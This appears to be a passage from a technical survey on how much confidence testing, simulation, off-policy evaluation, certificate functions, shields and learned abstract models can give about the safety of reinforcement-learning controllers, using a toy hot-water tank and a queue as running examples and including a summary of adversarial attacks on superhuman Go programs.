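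Jones (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the same distance in 14 years. This is a fair point about mass-produced cars, but it helps less with a one-of-a-kind heating plant. The fleet would also have to keep the same software and pattern of use for 14 years. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, whose message Jones quotes, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume such things stay constant. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

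Strigini prefers to ask how much a test adds to the confidence an engineer already had. If the engineer starts with a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that causes a failure one day in 1,000, then 3,000 failure-free days lower that chance to about 0.5 percent. If the suspected fault causes a failure one day in a million, the same test lowers the chance only from 10 to 9.97 percent. Strigini and Bev Littlewood made this argument about airliners in 1993. The flying done before certification added almost nothing to the case that an airliner would meet its target of one accident in a billion flying hours.

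### What simulation adds

A simulator that takes one second to simulate a day can cover 3 million days in 50 minutes on 1,000 processors. The resulting bound of one failure in a million days applies only to the simulator, which leaves out any fault that nobody has modelled. Engineers have measured gaps between simulation and reality in a factory's energy system.

Simulation also makes it possible to study rare events by making them common. Suppose heavy draws occur independently with probability 0.1 per step, and the tank goes cold only if all six steps of a test have one. The probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, so plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to see 100 failures. An engineer can instead simulate heavy draws with probability 0.5. One run in 64 then fails, and each failure counts with the weight

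$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^6 = 0.000064,$$

which corrects for the change. About 6,400 runs now produce 100 failures, and the estimate is still right on average, since $0.000064/64$ is one in a million. This technique, importance sampling, works well when the engineer knows how the system fails. If the tank can also go cold through a faulty sensor, making heavy draws more common does nothing to reveal it.

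A limited number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a method that tests a random sample of situations both in reality and in simulation. It then adds the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes to the average from many further simulations. For example, if a robot fails in 10 of 200 real trials where the simulator predicted 4 failures, the correction is 3 percentage points, and a failure rate of 2 percent in the further simulations becomes 5 percent.

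*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same method for robots that handle objects. It computes one confidence interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, then adds the two. The correction, which depends on the real trials, gets about nine tenths of the permitted chance of error, and more simulation cannot narrow its interval. If real and simulated outcomes agree on all of 1,000 days, the simulator could still be wrong on about three days in 1,000, so the method is of little use for one-in-a-million failures.

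### Why a policy's trials are rarely independent

The 3/$n$ rule requires independent trials from a fixed distribution. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy has no fixed distribution of inputs, because its actions help determine which states come next.

Steps in the same run therefore can't be counted as independent trials. The toy tank takes 3,000 steps in just over six days, and 3,000 safe steps in one mild week are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Whole runs can be independent if each one starts afresh, but a plant that runs continuously never restarts. A slowly growing queue is even worse because each day begins in a state that no earlier day covered.

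Testing one policy also provides little information about the policy that replaces it. Suppose a policy that holds the tank at 60 °C runs safely for a thousand days, and retraining then produces one that saves gas by holding it at 47 °C. Those thousand days provide almost no information about how the plant performs under a heavy draw at 47 °C.

Choosing a policy by its test results can also make the bound wrong. If an engineer tests 100 policies that each fail on 1.5 percent of days, about one will get through 300 days without failure. The rule would wrongly bound that policy's failure rate at 1 percent. A bound that holds for all 100 policies at once is 7.6/$n$, so the test would have to last 760 days to support a 1 percent limit.

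### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Other agents can change the distribution completely. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, learns mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They kept KataGo's network fixed and let the second program query it on any position, but the second program had to win by making ordinary legal moves.

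The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained another attacker against the protected version, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits, or steps of search, per move. With 10 million visits per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman, the unprotected KataGo still lost 72 percent of games.

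The attacking program loses to amateur Go players. Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could learn its ring attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

A record of ordinary games can't rule out such a weakness. Even if a pattern never came up in 100 million games of self-play, the 3/$n$ rule would only bound how often it occurs in self-play. An opponent who has learned to produce the pattern can do so in nearly every game.

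In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training attackers against each resulting Go program. The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who had already added hand-made ring positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different architecture, a vision transformer.

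| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 percent to 27 percent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. The defences failed because each new attacker found a variant that the training had not covered, usually another kind of ring. People find all the variants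 about equally easy to handle.

Later networks may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with conventional ones and cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70 to 24 percent. However, they measured this on 24 existing games, and a fixed set of attacks is easier to resist than attacks newly trained against the network. KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. These networks are stronger than their predecessors, but neither greater strength nor a transformer architecture protected earlier programs from a newly trained attacker.

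A heating plant has no such opponent, because hot-water demand doesn't adapt to a policy's weaknesses. A bad state that arises once in a million years may therefore be acceptable there. The Go results matter more for systems in which people respond to the policy. They are also evidence that a policy can perform well on average and still have a large, systematic fault. They suggest a better way to test, which is to train an attacker against a simulated plant to find faults that random trials would miss.

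### Estimating a new policy from old data

Trying a new policy on a real plant exposes the plant to its mistakes. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating the new policy's performance from records of the old one. It uses importance weights again, this time for actions. A recorded run of $T$ steps counts with the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t \mid x_t)},$$

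where $\pi(u \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy chooses action $u$ in state $x$. The plant's own transition probabilities cancel out, so the engineer doesn't need to know them. The weighted average return is correct on average if the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition, because it always does the same thing at a given temperature and its records contain nothing about the alternatives.

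The weights can become enormous over long runs. A ratio of 1.2 per step gives $1.2^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^7$, after 100 steps. Suppose the old policy turns the heater on with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. Each "on" then multiplies the weight by 1.2 and each "off" by 0.8. A run with 50 of each has a weight of only 0.13, although the average weight is exactly 1. Rare runs with enormous weights raise the average, and most sets of records don't include them. For estimating an average, 1,000 recorded runs provide about as much information as 20 runs of the new policy. With the same small change over a full day of 480 steps, even 100 million recorded days would provide less information than one day of the new policy.

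High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Philip Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015, replaces the single estimate of a new policy's expected return with a lower bound that holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 percent. If a run scores 1 for meeting the specification and 0 otherwise, the bound applies to the probability of meeting it over that run's length.

The simplest such bound needs a number of runs proportional to the square of the largest possible weight. A margin of 0.01 requires about 15,000 runs without weights and $10^{20}$ with weights of up to $8 \times 10^7$. The remedy is to clip large weights, for example by replacing every weight above 10 with 10. If returns are never negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound stays valid. With weights clipped at 10, the same margin requires 1.5 million runs, but the bound may be far below the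 policy's true expected return.

### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement uses old data to decide whether to replace a policy. Delgrange describes the classic method, which accepts a new policy only if it does better than the old one in every model of the environment that is consistent with the data. A common variant copies the old policy's behaviour wherever the data are too sparse. With high probability, the new policy's expected return is then no worse than the old one's, up to a stated tolerance.

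This takes a lot of data even for the toy tank, which has only 123 state-action pairs. A standard bound requires about 7,200 samples of each pair to ensure that the errors in its next-state probabilities add up to at most 0.1. That comes to five years of operation if the samples are spread evenly across the pairs. Knowing that the temperature moves only a few degrees per step would reduce the number of samples needed, but errors of 0.1 per step can accumulate over a long run.

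*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks that learn while they act. The method trains a model to predict transitions and rewards, and keeps each new policy within a defined neighbourhood of the current one. Under the theory's conditions, every update improves the expected return and training converges. The guarantee depends on the model's prediction errors. Similar errors can be used to derive PAC bounds for small models that stand in for the real system during verification. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or beat PPO and other strong methods.

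These scores show that the restriction on updates does not necessarily make a policy play worse. They are not evidence about safety, because the theorem is about expected return, which can rise even as violations become more common.

### Staying close to a tested policy

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds the probability of a violation directly. It tests an already fairly safe base policy on $N$ independent runs. If none violates the specification, the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is the exact form of the 3/$n$ rule. A similar formula covers tests in which some runs fail.

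They then require that the new policy never choose any action with more than $\alpha$ times the probability (or probability density) that the base policy gives it. Over $T$ steps, no trajectory can become more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely. Adding up all the trajectories that violate the specification gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

The weights that make off-policy estimates unreliable therefore provide a bound, and it holds before anyone has run the new policy. The bound doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities or the cause of the violations, but the starting states and the plant must behave as they did in the tests. Both policies must also act partly at random. At each step, the method replaces the new policy's proposed distribution of actions with the closest one that satisfies the limit. This takes milliseconds and also works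 during training.

In the experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 test runs gave the base policy a bound of 0.009 at 99.99999 percent confidence. To keep $T$ small, the researchers made the policy act a tenth as often and cut the longest permitted run from 100 steps to 21. The bound still reached 1, making it useless, at $\alpha \approx 1.25$. At $\alpha = 1.12$, the bound was about 0.1, and the vehicle reached the goal only 2.1 percent sooner than under the base policy.

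The real risk was much lower than the bound suggested. With $\alpha = 100$, a policy trained under the restriction was 14.3 percent faster, and 1,000 new test runs gave an upper bound of about 0.025 on its probability of violating the specification. A policy trained without regard to the hazard was 19.3 percent faster at the same $\alpha$ but violated the specification much more often. The formula gives no useful bound for either policy, so an engineer can distinguish them only by running them.

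Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only short tasks. The bound also applies to each run separately, so 1,000 training runs with a bound of 0.1 could include 100 violations on average. The hot-water tank has 480 steps per day, so keeping the daily bound at 0.1 from the same starting value of 0.009 would limit $\alpha$ to 1.005. The new policy could then raise the probability of any action by at most half a percent of its old value.

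## What can certificate functions and shields guarantee, and on what conditions?

Bounds from testing weaken as the run gets longer. A certificate function avoids this by replacing a claim about all later steps with an inequality about a single step.

### From one step to all time

The proof for the hot-water tank already worked this way: no single step leads out of the range from 45 to 85 °C, so no number of steps can. A barrier function expresses the same argument as three conditions on a function $B$ of the state:

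- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(x') \le 0$ at the next state, whatever the disturbance.

For the tank, $B(x) = |x - 65| - 20$ meets all three conditions. A barrier function proves that the system avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches a target state.

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to a desired state. It is zero at that state and positive everywhere else, and each step reduces it by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$:

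$$V(x') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value, so with $\kappa = 0.1$ it falls below 1 percent of that value within 44 steps. If the tank's draw is a constant 1 degree per step, the temperature settles at 67 °C, and $V(x) = |x - 67|$ is a Lyapunov function on the whole range. Here $\kappa = 1/18$, because the proportional decrease is smallest at 85 °C, where $V$ falls from 18 to 17.

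Many tasks need both properties. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines them for "reach while avoid" tasks, in which a system must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. The certificate function is at most $\beta$ at every starting state and at least $\alpha$, a larger number, at every unsafe state. Wherever the function is at most $\beta$ and the system has not reached the goal, the next step must lower the function's value by at least $\varepsilon$. The value therefore never rises to $\alpha$, so the system avoids the unsafe states. Because the value cannot keep falling forever on a bounded region, the system must also reach the goal.

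All these inequalities concern one step, so a verifier for single decisions can check them by treating the policy, the plant model and the certificate as one large function. Such tools search boxes of states, but the set of states on which a certificate works is rarely a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the usual solution, which is to choose a threshold $\rho$ and prove that every state in the box either has $V(x) \ge \rho$ or leads to a state that is still in the box and has a sufficiently lower $V$. A trajectory that starts in the box with $V$ below $\rho$ then never leaves the box. The guarantee covers only those starting states, which may be a small part of the box.

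### When the noise never stops

In a random system, a function that falls on average may still rise on an unlucky step. A supermartingale is a function whose expected next value is never above its current value. Suppose that $V$ is such a function, is never negative, and is at least $\lambda$ at every unsafe state. If the system starts at $x_0$, then

$$P(\text{ever unsafe}) \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\lambda}.$$

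This holds because we can stop each run when $V$ first reaches $\lambda$, and the expected value of $V$ will still be at most $V(x_0)$. If a share $p$ of runs reach $\lambda$, those runs alone contribute at least $\lambda p$ to the expected value, so $\lambda p \le V(x_0)$.

Take a single queue that gains a job with probability 0.3 at each step and loses one with probability 0.7. The function $V(n) = (7/3)^n$ has exactly the same expected value after a step as before it, as long as the queue is not empty:

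$$0.3\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{n+1} + 0.7\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{n-1} = \left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{n}.$$

The probability that a queue of length 1 reaches 20 before it empties is therefore at most $V(1)/V(20) = (3/7)^{19}$, or about $10^{-7}$. The exact probability is $5.8 \times 10^{-8}$, so the bound is less than twice the true value. Calculating the bound requires no simulation, but it does not limit how long the queue takes to empty.

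The guarantee covers only the time before the queue empties. An empty queue cannot get shorter, so $V$ rises there from 1 to 1.4 on average and the condition fails. If arrivals never stop, the queue will eventually reach 20 with probability 1, because any 20 consecutive steps have a chance of about $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$ of bringing 20 new jobs, and over unlimited time such a run is certain to occur. Starting from empty, the queue takes about 100 million steps on average to reach 20, or just over three years at one step per second.

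No certificate can prove that this queue stays below 20 jobs forever, because the claim is false. An engineer has to settle for a weaker guarantee. One such guarantee limits the probability of reaching 20 within a fixed period. Since $V$ rises by at most 0.4 per step on average, the probability of reaching 20 within $T$ steps, starting from an empty queue, is at most $(1 + 0.4T)/V(20)$, which is 0.15 percent for a day of one-second steps. Another guarantee is stability. The squared length $n^2$, which Pavse and colleagues used to shape the training cost, changes by at most $1 - 0.8n$ per step on average. Since $n^2$ can't be negative, its average can't keep falling, so the long-run average of $n$ is at most $1/0.8 = 1.25$ jobs. The true average is 0.75. Violations are also rare, since the queue holds 20 or more jobs for only about 1.4 seconds a year.

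Researchers have sometimes overlooked this limit. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan on one kind of barrier function for noisy systems. According to that paper's title, the function's almost-sure safety guarantees "do not hold". The tank avoids this problem because its draw never exceeds 2 degrees per step and the heater can always make up the loss, whereas unfavourable random events in the queue can add up without limit.

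Tasks with an end avoid the problem too. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, study noisy systems that must reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region. Their certificate starts at 1 or below, is at least $\lambda$ in the unsafe region, and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at each step until the system reaches the target. The system then succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/\lambda$. They improve this bound by noting that $V$ can climb only so far in one step, so a violation takes at least some number of steps $N$. If each step also multiplies the expected value by at most $\gamma$, which is less than 1, the probability of success is at least

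$$1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the experiment's step sizes, $\lambda = 100$ gives a bound of 0.9987 instead of 0.99. The difference matters when a task has many stages, because the bounds multiply. Over ten stages, a bound of 0.99 per stage guarantees only 0.90 for the whole task, while 0.9987 per stage guarantees 0.987.

### Training a certificate alongside the policy

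A person had to devise the function $(7/3)^n$, but for a neural policy, researchers usually train a second network to serve as the certificate, in a loop that alternates between training and verification. The training step samples states and penalises every violation of the certificate's conditions. When no sampled state violates them, a verifier searches the whole region. If it finds a violation, the researchers add that state and some of its neighbours to the training data and start again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how the network was trained. Without that proof, a certificate that has passed tests on samples guarantees nothing.

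Mandal and colleagues applied this loop to a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity, and the speed limit tightens as the craft gets closer. With ordinary training, networks with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 units docked in all of 4,000 trials but obeyed the speed limit in only 11, 30 and 5 percent of them, respectively.

Within a 12-hour limit, the basic loop produced a verified certificate in only one run, for the smallest starting area. The researchers then fixed the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, which left less to learn and check. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. To cover positions farther away, they trained a chain of controllers, each bringing the craft into the region that the next one already covers. A chain of five covered starting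 positions up to 11 metres away along each axis and took a little over nine hours.

This is real progress on a problem that earlier methods could not verify, but it is still far from the original task. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) say that the original benchmark starts the craft up to 150 metres away and uses 256 units per layer, whereas they used 20. The verified square has less than 1 percent of the original area. They also proved that a controller always docks, using $k$-induction, which checks $k$ consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. Several methods based on reachable sets failed to prove this.

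The proof of arrival also sets only a loose limit on how long arrival takes. The certificates had to fall by at least $10^{-7}$ per step, so a fall of one unit could take ten million steps. In simulation, most of the networks that learned to dock needed between 50 and 60 steps.

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a point that moves among nine rooms under random noise and must not touch the walls. Although the state has only two variables, the method could not certify a policy trained for the whole route, and that policy sometimes hit a wall. They then split the route into trips between neighbouring rooms and gave the method four hours for each. It found a verified route of three trips, though not the seemingly simplest one through the bottom-right room.

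Newer work mostly makes the verification step faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two bottlenecks: the size of the certificate network and the number of state variables. It replaces exact solvers with linear upper and lower bounds on the certificate and its slope, and can verify larger networks than solver-based methods. Another approach trains directly on the verifier's bounds to make the network easy to verify. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this made a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor five times faster to verify than the ordinary loop did. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates for continuously noisy systems, including a two-variable pendulum and a chaotic system with three variables,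 with a required success probability of 0.95. In a separate scaling test, it verified systems with three to five variables for which an earlier method found no valid certificate.

### Invariant sets with a chosen shape

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, give proofs for unlimited time without a trained certificate. They compute over-approximations of the set of reachable states until a further step adds no new states. They describe each set with template polyhedra, whose faces must point in directions the user chose in advance.

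Whether the method works depends on the choice of directions. In their cruise-control problem, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Both cars' positions increase forever, so any set that records them never stops growing. Upright boxes also do not record the gap between the cars, which causes a false alarm. Octagons record the gap but also the positions, so the computation never finishes. The researchers chose directions that record the gap and the difference in speed, but not the positions. The resulting set is unbounded because it allows the cars to be anywhere on the road, but it is still enough to prove that they never collide.

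Bacci and colleagues' method proved 20 of 22 cruise-control policies safe. With a sensor error of only 0.05, it proved 5 safe. They conclude that few policies remain safe under this error, but failing to prove a policy safe doesn't show that it is unsafe, so some of the other 17 may also be safe.

| System | State variables | Proved result | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Safe forever, 11 of 11 policies | 40 s | Bacci and colleagues |
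| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Safe forever, 3 of 6 policies (4 of 6 with shorter time steps) | 174 s (67 s) | Bacci and colleagues |
| Cruise control | 6 | Safe forever, 20 of 22 policies | 171 s | Bacci and colleagues |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Docks within the speed limit | About 9 h | Mandal and colleagues |
| Nine rooms with noise | 2 | Reaches the target with a stated probability | Up to 4 h per trip | Žikelić and colleagues |
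| Random linear systems | 50 | Converges to the desired state | 46 s | Korda |

### Known equations, bounded regions, few variables

Korda's result, in the last row of the table, is an outlier. Korda used semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently, to search for polynomial certificates. The method covers an infinite state space, and it certified every stable example Korda generated. But the systems were linear apart from the network, and the 50-variable system's network had only ten units. With 100 units, setting up the problem alone took more than two hours. Korda suggests that typical cases like these may be easier than the undecidability of the general problem implies.

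The number of variables severely limits formal verification for nonlinear systems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports large speed-ups from graphics processors but calls formal verification in high dimensions an open challenge for the field. Verification also restricts the size of the networks. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, observe that the growing complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit confidence in them.

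Most neural certificates also require a bounded region. Žikelić and colleagues' method requires a closed and bounded state space, so it doesn't apply to a queue of unlimited length, even though $(7/3)^n$ is a valid certificate for one. An engineer could verify queues of up to 1,000 jobs, but would need a separate argument for longer ones.

Every method in the table takes the system's equations as given. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) relaxes this condition by using data to learn a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. A solver confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a region of the three-variable state space, but the proof depends on the method's assumptions about the data.

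### Shields and action filters

When nobody can verify the policy, an engineer can leave it unverified and check its actions instead. A shield is a run-time component that replaces any proposed action that could lead to a violation. The toy tank's next temperature, $x + 3u - d$, stays between 45 and 85 °C for every draw $d$ from 0 to 2 if

$$\frac{47 - x}{3} \le u \le \frac{85 - x}{3}.$$

Suppose the tank is at 46 °C and the policy chooses to turn the heater off. The shield instead sets the heater to one third of full power, so even the largest draw leaves the tank at 45 °C. Between 47 and 82 °C, the shield allows every action.

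A filter based on a barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Let $h(x) = x - 45$ be the margin above the lower limit, and require that no step remove more than a fraction $\alpha$ of it. This gives

$$3u \ge 2 - \alpha(x - 45),$$

and the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one that the policy proposed. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it starts to demand heat below 55 °C and demands one third of full power at 50 °C. With $\alpha = 1$, it waits until 47 °C, as the shield does. Vertovec and colleagues verify the condition that makes such a filter possible, which is that every state in the protected set has at least one permitted action.

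That condition can fail if the shield checks only one step ahead. Suppose production starts with a burst that can draw 4 degrees per step for up to ten steps. Even at full power, the tank loses a degree per step, so a tank at 47 °C when the burst begins will unavoidably fall below 45 °C on the third step. The shield has to keep the tank at 55 °C or above whenever a burst could begin. There must also be at least ten quieter steps between bursts, since the tank may gain only one degree per step while it recovers. If bursts can last forever, no safe set exists, so no shield can exist either. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which uses data to enlarge a shield's safe set, has to assume that a non-empty safe set is available at the start.

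The inequality for the tank doesn't contain the policy, so the guarantee depends only on the shield and its model. It holds for an untrained network as well as a good one, and it still holds after retraining. The shield can also protect the plant during training. The guarantee no longer holds if someone switches off the shield or the model is wrong. For example, if a sensor reads 3 degrees too high, a tank at 45 °C appears to be at 48 °C, the shield allows the heater to stay off, and the tank can fall to 43 °C.

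Training a policy behind a shield can make it more dependent on the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds a shield from a model of a grid world and computes the risk of every action in every state. In one task, an opponent tries to catch the agent, and the shield is built on the assumption that the opponent plays as well as possible. The paper describes it as a benefit that the agent can concentrate on its task without having to discover how to avoid capture. But such an agent may never learn to avoid capture and could do badly without the shield.

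### What shields cost

Corsi and colleagues measured how much computing time a shield added for their five particle-steering policies, which had no collisions once shielded. The shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of actions, but it had to check all of them, and episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without it. To reduce this, they used a verifier to find regions where the policy's own action is always safe, and switched the shield off there. The shield then ran in 29 to 45 percent of steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as much computing time as without it. The verification took about two hours per policy and would have to be repeated after retraining. In a second task, with a wheeled robot, even the full shield slowed episodes less than fivefold. The researchers skipped formal verification in that task, so switching off the shield left only a probabilistic guarantee.

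Slow computation hardly matters for a plant that acts every three minutes, but lost performance may matter more. A shield that keeps the tank at 55 °C to guard against rare bursts prevents a policy from saving gas at 47 °C, even on days with no burst. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the shield's replacement action is safe but not necessarily the best safe action.

A shield can also stop the system from doing its job. Bacci and colleagues point out that a car that always brakes is trivially safe. A shield that enforces the tank's lower temperature limit would block any pipe flush that cools the tank below 45 °C, even if the flush was long overdue. Preventing this requires guaranteeing progress as well as safety, as the certificates for spacecraft docking do.

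Many shields accept a small risk at each step, because forbidding every action with any risk could leave no action to take. This risk accumulates over many steps. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* requires the next state to stay in the safe set with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 480 steps a day, the chance of leaving the set at least once in a day could be as high as 38 percent. Limiting the daily risk to 0.1 percent requires an $\varepsilon$ of about two in a million, and the shield's model must be accurate enough to justify a value that small.

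Partial observation makes shields both stricter and larger. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by 1 degree, a reading of 46.5 °C could mean 45.5 °C, so the shield must require half power where an exact reading would require one sixth. If the error could reach 20 degrees, a reading of 65 °C could mean either 45 or 85 °C. The heater must run at two thirds of full power or more at 45 °C and be off at 85 °C, so no action is certain to be safe. Earlier readings can narrow the possibilities, but the shield then has to keep track of every set of states the system might be in. With 41 whole-degree temperatures, there are about 2 trillion such sets.

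*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this growth by building several local shields, each for a small part of the problem. It reports shields for problems two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. If ten tanks with 41 temperatures each are independent, separate shields need to cover only 410 states in total, instead of $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ joint ones. The local shields must also be compatible, so the method passes information between them. For example, if the ten tanks share a boiler that can heat only three at full power, and all ten cool to 45 °C together, their shields will require more than twice the heat that the boiler can supply.

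## Can a smaller or more readable model be verified instead?

Certificates and shields usually require the system's equations, and formal proofs are practical only for systems with few variables. An engineer who has only a simulator, or whose network is too large to analyse, can replace the environment, the network or both with a simpler model and verify that instead. A model checker, a program that searches a finite model exhaustively, then computes how likely the model is to violate the specification. This result applies to the real system only if there is also a bound on how much the model and the system can differ.

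### Learning a small model from simulation

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replace both the environment and the network. They start with a trained policy and a simulator whose equations they do not need to know. They then train a latent model, which is a small MDP that imitates the simulator, and an embedding, which maps each real state to one of the model's latent states. A new policy, the latent policy, chooses actions from the latent state alone.

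Rounding the tank's temperature to whole degrees is an embedding made by hand. The learned embedding is a neural network that outputs a string of bits, so nine bits give 512 latent states and 14 bits give 16,384. The method reserves some bits for labels such as "unsafe" and copies them from the real state, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a latent state. Training sets the other bits to group states with similar behaviour.

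Training also copies the original policy's behaviour into the latent policy, a process called distillation, by reducing the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' behaviour. This distance is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be shifted to turn one probability distribution into another. On five standard control problems, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the latent policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better. A model checker then computed the latent policies' risk of failure in models of 512 to 16,384 states. Delgrange and colleagues stress that the guarantees hold only for the latent policy, not for the original network.

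Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, avoid distillation by learning the policy and the model together. Their method, WAE-DQN, uses a deep Q-network whose input is the latent state. At each step, WAE-DQN embeds the current state, takes an action and stores the result. It then uses stored results to improve first the latent model's accuracy and then the Q-values. Both updates can change the embedding, so the target network also includes a copy of it.

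### How far the model can be from reality

The transition loss $L$ measures the latent model's error. For a given state and action, the simulator and the latent model each give a probability distribution over the next latent state. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the simulator gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. $L$ is the average of this distance over the states that the latent policy visits.

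Suppose the specification is to reach a goal without entering a bad state. A run that succeeds at step $n$ scores $\gamma^n$, a run that fails scores 0, and the value of a state is the expected score from there. If we run the simulator and the model side by side, we can match their random outcomes so that they diverge with an average probability of $L$ per step. A divergence changes the score by at most 1, and later divergences count for less. The average gap between the real and predicted values is therefore at most

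$$\gamma L + \gamma^2 L + \gamma^3 L + \dots = \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

An average over all visited states can hide a large gap at the start of a run, which is usually where an engineer needs the guarantee. The method assumes that the simulator runs in episodes and passes through a reset state between them. If the reset state accounts for a share $\xi$ of all steps, which is 1 divided by the average episode length, the gap there is at most $1/\xi$ times the average gap. This leads to the bound for the starting states:

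$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{latent}}| \le \frac{L}{\xi(1-\gamma)}.$$

The table shows what both bounds require for $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of 100 steps. The last row gives the number of simulated steps needed to estimate each bound to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

| | Average over visited states | Starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Bound if L = 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |
| L needed for a bound of 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
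| Steps needed if L = 0.01 | About 6 million | About 300 billion |

Values lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 100 provides no information, and a bound of 0.99 provides almost none. More samples make the estimate of the bound more precise but do not make the model more accurate. Six million steps would take 34 years on a plant that acts every three minutes, so in practice the samples have to come from a simulator.

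The losses in the experiments were far too large for either bound to be useful. In the 2025 study, the upper limits on $L$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.78, so even the best model had an average bound of about 32. In the 2023 study, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, and the lowest gives an average bound of 13. The model checker's results for the latent models may be close to the true values, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

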